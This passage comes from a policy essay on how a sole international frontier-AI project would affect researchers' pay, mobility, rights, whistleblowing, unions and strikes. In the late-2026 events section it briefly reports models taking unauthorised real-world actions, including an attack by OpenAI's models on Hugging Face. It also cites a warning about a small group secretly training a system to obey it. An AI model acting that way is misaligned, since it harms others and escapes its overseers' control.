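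The rules also allow an exit ban of six months to three years for people who return after endangering national security abroad. HRIC (2026), the newsletter of a human rights group, notes that a provincial government can impose this ban once an embassy or consulate has verified what the person did. Such a rule may discourage an AI researcher working in California from coming home, even for a visit. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), warned that the authorities can define such offences vaguely and adjust them easily.

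By late September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026). It was unclear whether this applied to the families of everyone on the list. A traveller whose relatives stay behind has a strong reason to return.

These measures are too recent for anyone to know how many people they have kept in China. ThePrint's article suggests they could backfire by prompting ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers, before they become important enough to restrict. Negotiating a treaty could cause the same problem on a larger scale. If researchers expected an exit ban in two years, those who most valued their freedom could leave before it took effect.

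### What non-competes do to pay and mobility

Most leading American AI researchers have never had an enforceable non-compete, because California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't recognise them. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban nearly all non-competes in 2024, but a court struck the rule down and the agency dropped its appeal in September 2025.

Noncompete clauses are legal in Britain, and Google DeepMind uses them. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some DeepMind staff in Britain could not join a competitor for six months after leaving, and some senior researchers for a year. The company kept paying some of them during that time. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that people at DeepMind contacted him every week in despair about how to escape. So the clauses hold back people who evidently still want to leave.

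The best evidence on technology workers comes from Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues (2022). *Locked In?* examines Hawaii's 2015 ban on non-competes for this group. The ban raised these workers' rate of job changes by 11 percent and new hires' pay by 4 percent. The paper also uses records from thirty states to show that technology workers stayed longer in each job where courts enforced non-competes more strictly. They also earned less, both in those jobs and in later ones.

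Non-competes seem to hurt narrow specialists the most. Michigan began enforcing them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old competition law. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patents to follow inventors from job to job and found that they moved less often after the change. The drop was sharpest among inventors who worked in narrow technical fields or whose skills were specific to their company. Pre-training researchers work in a narrow field and have company-specific skills.

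In *Regional disadvantage?* (2015), Marx, Singh and Fleming found that Michigan's change also pushed some inventors to states that didn't enforce non-competes, especially inventors whose patents had more impact. Non-competes could create a similar problem for MAGIC, because a former MAGIC scientist kept out of good lawful jobs would have more reason to consider a country outside the treaty.

The effects on pay are modest in these studies, but people under a non-compete in Hawaii or Michigan could join a competitor once it expired. At MAGIC, the ban on rivals would already have removed the best alternatives, and a non-compete would reduce the value of the next-best ones. In the earlier bargaining example, a researcher who could earn $1 million in applied AI got $3.7 million from the project. If a non-compete cut the applied option to $500,000, the researcher would get $3.35 million under the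 same formula.

### Why people might refuse to join

A restriction on leaving can also make it harder to recruit. Once someone has made a commitment that is hard to undo, the other side can demand better terms, and a sensible person who foresees this won't make the commitment. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

Suppose a new graduate can earn $1 million a year in applied AI, and the project offers $1.2 million. Its non-compete would limit former staff to jobs that pay $600,000. The graduate expects the project to honour its offer for two years and then cut pay to $600,000, since nobody could get more by leaving. Over ten years the project would pay $7.2 million and applied AI $10 million, so the graduate declines. Without the non-compete, the project couldn't cut pay below $1 million, and it would pay at least $10.4 million over ten years.

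The project could still recruit this graduate with a signing bonus of slightly more than $2.8 million. It could also guarantee future pay, or promise a full salary for as long as the non-compete lasted. The advantage of the last option is that the project would pay for the restriction, so it would have a reason to keep it short and apply it only to people with valuable secrets.

Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2021) found signs of this kind of bargaining in *Noncompete Agreements in the US Labor Force*, a survey of 11,505 people. Workers who learned of their non-compete before accepting the job tended to have better pay and more training than workers without one. Those who learned of it only after accepting, about a third of people with non-competes, had no such advantage. The survey can't prove that early notice caused the higher pay, since better employers may also be more open about non-competes.

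New recruits to the project would know the terms in advance, because the treaty would be public. Its first staff would be in a weaker position. They would have built their careers at companies without such restrictions, and the ban would close those companies' frontier teams before the project offered these researchers a contract. Many could refuse and move to applied AI, but they would have to give up frontier work for good.

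### The right to leave and to choose work

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. Governments may restrict this right by law when necessary for certain purposes, including national security. The United States has ratified the covenant, while China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it.

In a 1999 comment on freedom of movement, the committee that interprets the covenant said that a restriction must be necessary and proportionate in each individual case. It gave the example that barring someone from leaving a country merely because they hold state secrets would fail this test. A blanket exit ban on everyone who had worked at the project would probably fail too.

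The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in *Bartik v. Russia* (2006). Bartik had worked on rockets for a state design bureau and had access to secrets. After he left, Russia refused him a passport for foreign travel when he wanted to visit his sick father in Germany. The court ruled against Russia, partly because someone who wants to betray a secret can do so without going abroad.

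That reasoning applies less well to AI researchers. A researcher can send a training recipe abroad in a message, but much of a researcher's value lies in diagnosing failing training runs or leading a team over several years, which is much harder to do from home under monitoring. A government could therefore make a better case for stopping a particular researcher who had accepted a job in a rogue state's laboratory, though it would have a weak case for stopping someone who wanted to attend a funeral.

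A separate UN treaty recognizes the right to work, which covers the chance to earn a living by work a person freely chooses. China has ratified the treaty, but the United States hasn't. The treaty doesn't give anyone a right to do dangerous work, and states already forbid private citizens to make nerve gas or nuclear weapons. A ban on frontier AI development could be lawful on the same grounds if the danger is real. MAGIC's non-compete is harder to defend because it would also keep people out of work that is legal for everyone else.

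Supporters of strict controls could reply that one defector might contribute to a catastrophe that kills everyone, including the person whose rights the controls would violate. That argument would be hard to reject if the danger were likely and only an exit ban could prevent it. But chip controls, monitoring and better pay could each prevent some of the same departures without confining anyone, and governments would have to show that these weren't enough.

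### Paying enough to make the job worth keeping

In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), the University of Chicago economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed using higher pay to deter officials from taking bribes. An official who could earn as much in another job has little to fear from dismissal, but one who is paid a premium risks losing that extra pay by taking a bribe.

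The same reasoning applies to a researcher whom an outside group offers money for a secret. Let G be the gain from leaking it, q the chance of detection, F the penalty and S the pay premium. S here means the total amount by which the researcher's remaining pay at the project exceeds what they could earn in other legal work. Someone who cares only about money won't leak if

q(S + F) ≥ G

Suppose the secret would bring $10 million, the chance of detection is 25 percent, and the penalty is as bad as losing $20 million. The penalty alone gives an expected loss of only $5 million. A premium S of $20 million would bring the total at stake to $40 million and the expected loss to $10 million, matching the gain. If the researcher has five years left at the project, it must pay $4 million a year more than other legal jobs do.

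A researcher who openly moves to a non-party's laboratory gives up the job for certain, so q is close to 1. G is then how much more the new job pays than other legal work, after subtracting the costs of exile. But F may be small, because the researcher's home country can't easily punish someone who has left. The table keeps G at $10 million and spreads the premium over five years.

| Misconduct | Chance of detection (q) | Penalty (F, $ million) | Premium needed (S, $ million) | Premium per year ($ million) |
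|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden leak, weak monitoring | 0.10 | 20 | 80 | 16 |
| Hidden leak | 0.25 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Hidden leak, better monitoring | 0.40 | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| Hidden leak, strong monitoring | 0.50 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Open departure, penalty enforceable | 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Open departure, penalty mostly out of reach | 1 | 2 | 8 | 1.6 |

Pay works much better against open departures than against hidden leaks. Each extra dollar of premium adds a dollar to the cost of leaving openly, but only 25 cents to the expected cost of a leak with a 25 percent chance of detection. Better monitoring is far more effective against leaks. Raising the chance of detection from 25 to 40 percent reduces the necessary premium by $15 million per person. But monitoring makes the job less pleasant, so some of that saving would go to compensating staff for it.

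A ban on rivals would change S, because dismissal from the project would end a researcher's lawful frontier career. Today, a researcher dismissed from one company can often get a similar job at another, unless the reason becomes known, so even very high pay may include only a small premium in Becker and Stigler's sense. The researcher in the bargaining example would earn $3.7 million a year at the project and $1 million in applied AI, so five years at the project would carry a premium of $13.5 million. The researcher would have more to lose from dismissal than before, even though their pay would have fallen by more than half.

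That is still short of the $20 million needed to deter a leak. The project would have to raise this researcher's pay to $5 million a year, $1.3 million more than bargaining would produce. Paying 200 people with valuable secrets an extra $1.3 million each would cost $260 million a year. The need to deter leaks gives a sole employer a reason not to use all its power over pay. If it paid each person only just enough to stay, S would be zero and nobody would fear losing the job.

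### Limits of the Becker–Stigler argument

Two studies of public employees suggest that higher pay works only alongside a real chance of detection. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), in *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption in the City of Buenos Aires*, studied the prices that public hospitals paid for basic supplies in 1996 and 1997, where overpricing was a sign of kickbacks. Prices fell by 15 percent in the first nine months of a crackdown. While auditing was most intense, buyers' pay made no difference to prices. Later, when auditing was less strict but still in place, better-paid buyers got lower prices. This fits the formula quite well, since a high chance of detection, q, makes the premium unnecessary.

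Ghana's government roughly doubled police salaries in 2010. *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?* (Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang, 2015) used data on lorry journeys to compare Ghana's police with its customs officers and with police in Burkina Faso, who had no such raise. After the raise, Ghana's police put more effort into collecting bribes and took more money. Officers who ran little risk of dismissal had no reason to behave better, whatever they earned. A project that paid well but couldn't detect leaks might get the same result, although police taking small bribes at a roadblock are very different from scientists selling secrets.

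The premium also gives people less to lose as they near retirement, because they have fewer years of pay left. Becker and Stigler's solution was a pension that an official would forfeit for misconduct. The project could, for example, hold back $1 million of a researcher's pay each year and release the total five years after they left, provided they hadn't joined an unsanctioned employer. After ten years the researcher would have $10 million at stake. Unlike MAGIC's non-compete, this would leave them free to take any lawful job.

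But such a pension creates a hold-up problem of its own. The project could save $10 million by falsely accusing someone, so recruits would trust the promise only if an independent tribunal decided such cases. Already rich researchers would also care less about losing the money, and those who leak out of conviction might not care at all.

### Paying people who don't work for the project

Pay at the project can't deter someone who has never worked there or has already left. The proposed ban would leave many such people, including the 800 researchers without a frontier job in the earlier market example. The MIRI team proposes funded places in safer research for them and cites two precedents. After the Second World War, Project Overcast brought German rocket engineers into well-paid American jobs. The closer precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which the United States,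 the European Union, Japan and Russia created after the Soviet Union collapsed.

The centre began work in Moscow in 1994. Soviet weapons scientists had lost most of their income, and Western governments feared that countries such as Iran or North Korea would hire them. The centre funded civilian research projects and paid the scientists directly. The United States also let some of them immigrate, with up to 750 visas for former Soviet scientists under a 1992 law.

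In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber tested whether Western funding made Russian scientists less willing to work in rogue states. They asked 602 physicists, biologists and chemists whether they would consider working in countries such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. About 20 percent said they would. Scientists with Western funding were significantly less likely to say so than similar scientists without it.

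Twenty percent is a high figure, but far fewer would have moved, because saying in a survey that you would consider a job commits you to nothing. Some respondents may have hidden their willingness, though. The comparison between the two groups is weaker evidence than an experiment, because Western funders may have chosen the best scientists, who had better prospects in Russia or the West anyway. Ball and Gerber adjusted for differences they could measure, but not for others, such as how a scientist felt about the West before applying for a grant.

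Ina Ganguli's *Saving Soviet Science* (2017) has a stronger design, although it studies a different programme. In 1993 a foundation set up by the financier George Soros gave more than 28,000 Soviet scientists $500 each, many months' pay for most of them. Applicants qualified if they had published at least three articles in leading journals in the previous few years. Ganguli compared scientists just above and just below this cutoff, who should have been alike in most other ways. The grants more than doubled the publications of scientists near the cutoff and made them significantly more likely to stay in science.

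Ganguli's result shows that a payment can keep people in their profession when their other income has collapsed. It is not direct evidence about rogue states, since most of these scientists had no weapons skills and many who left science took other jobs. Ball and Gerber asked about rogue states but measured only what people said. Together, the studies make it plausible that funded places would reduce departures, but they don't show by how much.

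Paying AI researchers to stay would cost far more per person. Soviet scientists' pay had fallen so low that $500 mattered, while the researchers in the examples could earn $1 million in applied AI. Paying all 800 researchers $2 million each, as in the earlier example, would cost $1.6 billion a year.

Governments would also have trouble deciding who qualified. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office reviewed projects in a similar Department of Energy programme and found that more than half of the about 6,450 scientists involved had never claimed any weapons experience. Russian and Ukrainian institutes said the money helped them recruit younger scientists, so it may have helped maintain the expertise that worried the funders. AI companies' lists of contributors would help identify people who had worked on frontier models before the ban. If later graduates could qualify too, students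 might learn to train large models just to get a place.

The places would also compete with the project. In the market example, the project pays its 1,200 researchers $1.4 million each. If they could all resign and take a $2 million place with fewer restrictions, the project would have to match that offer, which would cost at least an extra $720 million a year. The effect would be smaller for a star who bargains individually. In the earlier bargaining example, a $2 million alternative adds at most $700,000 a year to the star's pay.

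Governments could avoid much of this cost by paying $1.2 million for a place, which is more than applied AI pays but less than the project pays. They could also exclude anyone who had turned down or resigned from a job at the project, but a researcher who preferred a place might then do badly in the interview on purpose.

Governments would have to fund the places for as long as the researchers' knowledge was dangerous. The science centre operated in Russia for about two decades, until Russia withdrew in 2015 and the centre moved its headquarters to Kazakhstan. Over 20 years, 800 places at $2 million a year each would cost $32 billion. Any government that stopped paying early would leave experienced frontier researchers looking for work.

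## Resignation and collective pressure as checks on the employer

Researchers also use the threat of leaving to change what their employer does. If a safety researcher says a company is releasing models too fast, managers have more reason to listen when that person could be working for a competitor next month. The economist Albert Hirschman studied this kind of pressure in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Unhappy members of an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice.

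According to Hirschman, people who can easily leave an organisation are less willing to complain, but their complaints carry more weight because the organisation knows they can leave. His example of the first effect was the Nigerian railway, which stayed inefficient despite losing freight to lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries instead of demanding better trains, and the railway could do without their money because the state covered its losses.

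AI companies can't ignore departures so easily. Axios points out that departures interrupt projects and unsettle the people who stay, and each one may also strengthen a competitor. The project would have public money, like the railway, and no lawful competitor to strengthen. But while the railway's customers could switch to lorries, the project's researchers would have no other lawful employer for frontier work, so more of the critics among them might stay and argue.

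### How AI researchers have used exit and voice

Anthropic was founded by people who had resigned from OpenAI. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, left around the end of 2020 with a group of colleagues who disagreed with its leaders about how to develop AI. They issued no public ultimatum, and they didn't need a job offer from a rival because they could raise money to start one. OpenAI lost some of its strongest internal critics, though Anthropic may still have influenced it as a competitor. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy tying safety measures to its models' abilities, and OpenAI published a similar one three months later. But Anthropic's founding also added another company to the race to develop frontier AI.

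The most successful threat to resign came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might move to Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs, unless Altman returned and the board resigned. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

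This is strong evidence that employees have more influence over their employer when they can take a job at a rival. However, the employees used that influence against a board whose duty was to put OpenAI's mission above profit, and many of the employees had money at stake in a planned share sale. Someone who wants the project's board to be able to stop dangerous work might be glad if its staff couldn't overrule it this way.

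Safety researchers who left for rivals in 2024 had less effect on the company they left. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligent AI, had struggled to get enough computing power for it. When he resigned in May, he wrote that safety had lost out to new products, and he joined Anthropic about two weeks later. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed in August to concentrate on alignment. Both could continue their work, but OpenAI broke up Leike's team instead of giving it more computing power. The company also created a board committee on safety in May, though it was facing wider criticism at the time.

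Also in May 2024, OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo got a result without a job at a rival to go to. He had refused to sign an exit agreement that barred criticism of the company, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox exposed such agreements, OpenAI released most former employees from them. Hirschman wrote that protest, normally a chore, can occasionally become a highly desired end in itself. A few people like Kokotajlo would probably speak up at the project too, whatever the consequences.

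In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. The statement contained no threat to resign. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response. The companies were also investigating incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions in the real world, and might have paused anyway. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

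Jacob Coxon, the researcher in Nolan's title, had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon said in September that neither company was acting responsibly. Two senior Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported parts of this criticism but stayed at the company. Coxon objected to the AI race itself, so an offer from another frontier company would not have resolved the complaint.

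Weeks later, OpenAI fired three safety employees, two of whom had worked on its investigation of an attack by its models on the AI company Hugging Face. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni urged the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor what models are doing, and set clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They said their abrupt dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

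OpenAI gave a different account to Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It said it had found a pattern of misconduct in how the three handled information, and it did not link the firings to their contacts with METR, the outside auditor. In November it announced agreements with METR and three other assessors, which met part of the letter's first demand. But OpenAI had promised assessors such access before the firings, so the letter may have made no difference.

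### What the ban would take away

Everyone who signed the November 2023 letter had an offer from Microsoft. In the earlier bargaining example, a researcher who earned $8.6 million could move to a rival for up to $8 million, so leaving in protest might cost only $600,000 a year. Leaving the project for applied AI would cost the same person $2.7 million a year, so managers would take fewer resignation threats seriously.

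A rival's offer also makes it safer to act as a group. If 200 researchers threaten to resign but only ten do, those ten could lose their frontier careers without changing anything if there is no rival to hire them. The group could reduce this risk with a pledge that takes effect only after, say, 150 people have signed. But MAGIC's separate compartments would make it hard for researchers even to find out who agreed with them.

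The ban would also remove competitors like the one where Leike and Schulman continued their work. Some alignment researchers who needed the newest models would therefore stay and keep objecting, which could be better for the project's safety than losing them to a competitor. If the ban had existed in 2020, Amodei's group would have had to keep arguing inside OpenAI. OpenAI might have become more careful as a result, or it might have ignored them for years.

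Critics need outside experts who can judge whether they are right. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, warns that fewer projects would leave fewer people with the technical expertise and incentive to expose malpractice, such as a small group secretly training a system to obey that group. Experts at a rival company have a commercial reason to look for faults in competitors' systems, and they know from their own work which explanations are plausible. Coxon could compare OpenAI with Anthropic after working at both, but nobody at a sole legal developer could make such a comparison. Former staff could judge the project at first, but their knowledge would soon be out of date.

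Hadshar and Davidson discuss a merger of Western projects rather than a worldwide ban, and they call their conclusions very uncertain. Their point about outside experts would apply even more strongly under a worldwide ban, because Chinese companies could no longer serve as a comparison either.

Marks wrote that companies keep building systems they consider dangerous because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Internal critics at the project would still gain one advantage, because a manager couldn't tell them that a lawful rival would build the system anyway. If the treaty worked, a worried researcher would only have to show that the benefits of waiting justified the delay. But managers could again point to a rival if a large state stayed outside the treaty.

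### Tribunals and whistleblowers

Staff of international organisations usually can't sue their employer in national courts, because treaties give these organisations legal immunity. Special tribunals hear their complaints instead. The UN has its own, and the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO) serves dozens of other bodies, including CERN.

In some ways this would give researchers more protection than they have now. American companies can dismiss most employees without giving a reason, and Tomek Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason only orally. A tribunal can normally demand the grounds for a dismissal and overturn it if it broke the organisation's rules.

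An employee who wins an appeal against dismissal may still not get the job back. José Bustani headed the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons until its member states, under pressure from the United States, removed him in April 2002. The ILO tribunal ruled the following year that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he never returned to the post. A safety researcher who won a similar case would recover lost pay, perhaps long after the disputed model had gone into use.

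A whistleblower could also take evidence to a member state. In 2014, Anders Kompass, a senior UN human rights official, gave French authorities a confidential report about soldiers who had sexually abused children in the Central African Republic. Kompass believed the UN was failing to act. The UN suspended him in 2015, but its tribunal ordered an end to the suspension within weeks, and investigators later cleared him. He resigned in 2016, saying that the people responsible for the UN's failures had faced no consequences.

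France could investigate because the accused included its own soldiers. A government would need its own experts to understand a complaint about an AI training method, and some governments might ignore the complaint because they want faster development. Having many member states would help, since a researcher could approach another one. But MAGIC's secrecy agreements carry prison terms, so they would need an explicit exception for such reports, and someone would have to decide which officials could safely receive technical secrets.

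### Unions and separate teams

Only 3.7 percent of American workers in computing and mathematical occupations belong to a union, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures cited in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). High pay and company shares have given these workers less reason to organise. They would have more reason to organise if they worked for a project that paid less and gave no shares.

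Google DeepMind's British staff are already seeking union recognition. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) summarises a WIRED report that two unions applied to a government arbitration body on 12 November, after talks on voluntary recognition failed. The unions want a ballot covering about 1,000 employees, or 1,200 by Steinhorn's count. The company says it has acted in good faith and listened to supporters and opponents of a union.

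The organisers want a right to refuse certain projects, especially military ones, for ethical reasons. DeepMind argues that employees may bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. British law largely supports this. When the arbitration body orders an employer to recognise a union, the employer has to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to more. A union at the project could face the same limit unless the treaty gave it a say in safety.

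Publicity has changed DeepMind's position on a different issue. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who supported the union, resigned over military contracts and published her employment terms, which banned negative comments about the company for life. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind now wants to amend that clause, even for people who have already signed it. Liguori could bring about this change partly because she had left and could explain the contract to journalists. Someone who left MAGIC might go to prison for revealing as much about its work.

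The law can also help unions reach staff. Google admitted another union, Prospect, after a new law gave unions a right to enter British workplaces (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). Such a law might not apply to an international body with immunity. In 2013 the European Patent Office, by far the largest employer of patent examiners in Europe, restricted its staff's right to strike. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that immunity protected the office from a union lawsuit, and the ILO tribunal did not find the strike rules unlawful until 2021.

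Separate teams within the project could restore a little of what a rival employer provides. Suppose the project had three laboratories, each with its own director, hiring budget and share of the chips. If one director ignored a researcher's safety concerns, the researcher could move to another laboratory, and that laboratory could check the first one's work. This would fail if a central office could veto transfers or if one complaint ended a researcher's security clearance at all three laboratories.

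Forethought also argues that internal checks are easier to reverse than competition, because they depend on policy rather than on anyone's commercial survival. The project's governing body could merge the three laboratories to save money, or because one of them had embarrassed it. Today no single body can merge OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because their employees criticise one another's safety practices.

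### A few hundred people acting together

If the project's key researchers formed a union, the sole employer would face a sole supplier of their skills. Economists call this a bilateral monopoly, in which each side needs the other and neither can turn to a competitor.

Suppose the project produces work worth $5 billion a year, but only $1 billion without its 200 most important researchers, each of whom could earn $1 million a year in applied AI. The group adds $4 billion a year, or $20 million per researcher, so both sides gain from a deal that pays each researcher between $1 million and $20 million a year.

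Within these limits, pay depends on how long each side can hold out, as when one researcher bargains, and on whether the group stays united. Supply and demand alone can't determine it. If the researchers get 30 percent of the gap, as in the earlier examples, they each earn $6.7 million (1 + 0.3 × 19). If they get half, they each earn $10.5 million.

A researcher bargaining alone earned $3.7 million at the project because losing one person cost it $10 million a year. When one person leaves, colleagues can take over part of the work, but nobody can if all 200 leave at once. The table shows how the advantage of acting together shrinks if the project has replacements, such as newly trained staff or AI agents. Pay is in millions of dollars a year, and the last column again gives researchers 30 percent of the gap.

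| Who bargains | Least they would accept | Most the project would pay | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher | 1 | 10 | 3.7 |
| All 200 together | 1 | 20 | 6.7 |
| All 200, if replacements could do half the lost work | 1 | 10 | 3.7 |
| All 200, if replacements could do 90 percent of it | 1 | 2 | 1.3 |

Even the united group does worse in this example than one researcher with a strong rival bidder, who earned $8.6 million. The group may also be hard to hold together. The project could offer ten of the best researchers $12 million each to stay at work, and if they accepted, the others would lose much of their bargaining power. But the group could demand things an individual could hardly get, such as a safety review before every large training run.

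### Strikes against a dominant employer

The National Health Service employs most doctors in England and controls nearly all their specialist training posts. Between March 2023 and July 2024 its junior doctors went on strike for 44 days, demanding a raise of about 35 percent. In September 2024 they accepted a deal worth 22.3 percent on average over two years. The government had already granted part of that, and a new government had taken office in July, so the strikes probably explain only part of the raise. Doctors could also leave for jobs in Australia or elsewhere, an option researchers wouldn't have under a worldwide ban.

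Mass resignation has worked for doctors too. In February 2024 most of South Korea's roughly 13,000 trainee doctors quit their hospitals over a plan to admit 2,000 more medical students a year. The government ordered them back to work and threatened to suspend their licences, but in April 2025 it cut the following year's intake back to its old level. Hospitals employed the trainees, but the state controlled their licences and training, so they had few other ways to become specialists. The reversal also protected them from future competition and may have left patients worse off.

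American air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981 and failed. The federal government was almost the only employer for their skills, and the law forbade them to strike. When about 13,000 walked out, President Ronald Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them and barred them from returning, a ban that lasted until 1993. Supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had stayed at work kept much of the traffic moving.

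The project's researchers would be more like the doctors if only a few hundred people could lead its largest training runs, and more like the controllers if the project could replace them. Many of the 800 people left without frontier work in the earlier market example might take strikers' jobs. AI agents could weaken a strike further. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they wanted a union now, before companies could claim that automation had made researchers replaceable.

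Governments might also tolerate a long strike by researchers, because they would have created the project partly to slow development. A hospital can't put off an emergency, but the project could postpone a training run for a year without much harm, unless an unsanctioned employer was catching up. Rich researchers could also hold out for a long time, so a strike for higher pay could drag on.

A refusal to carry out one dangerous training run is different, because the strikers get what they want as long as nobody does the work. The treaty could protect this kind of refusal and still forbid walkouts by security staff or people who monitor deployed systems, since their absence could be dangerous within hours. But the protection would achieve little if the project could finish the run with AI agents.
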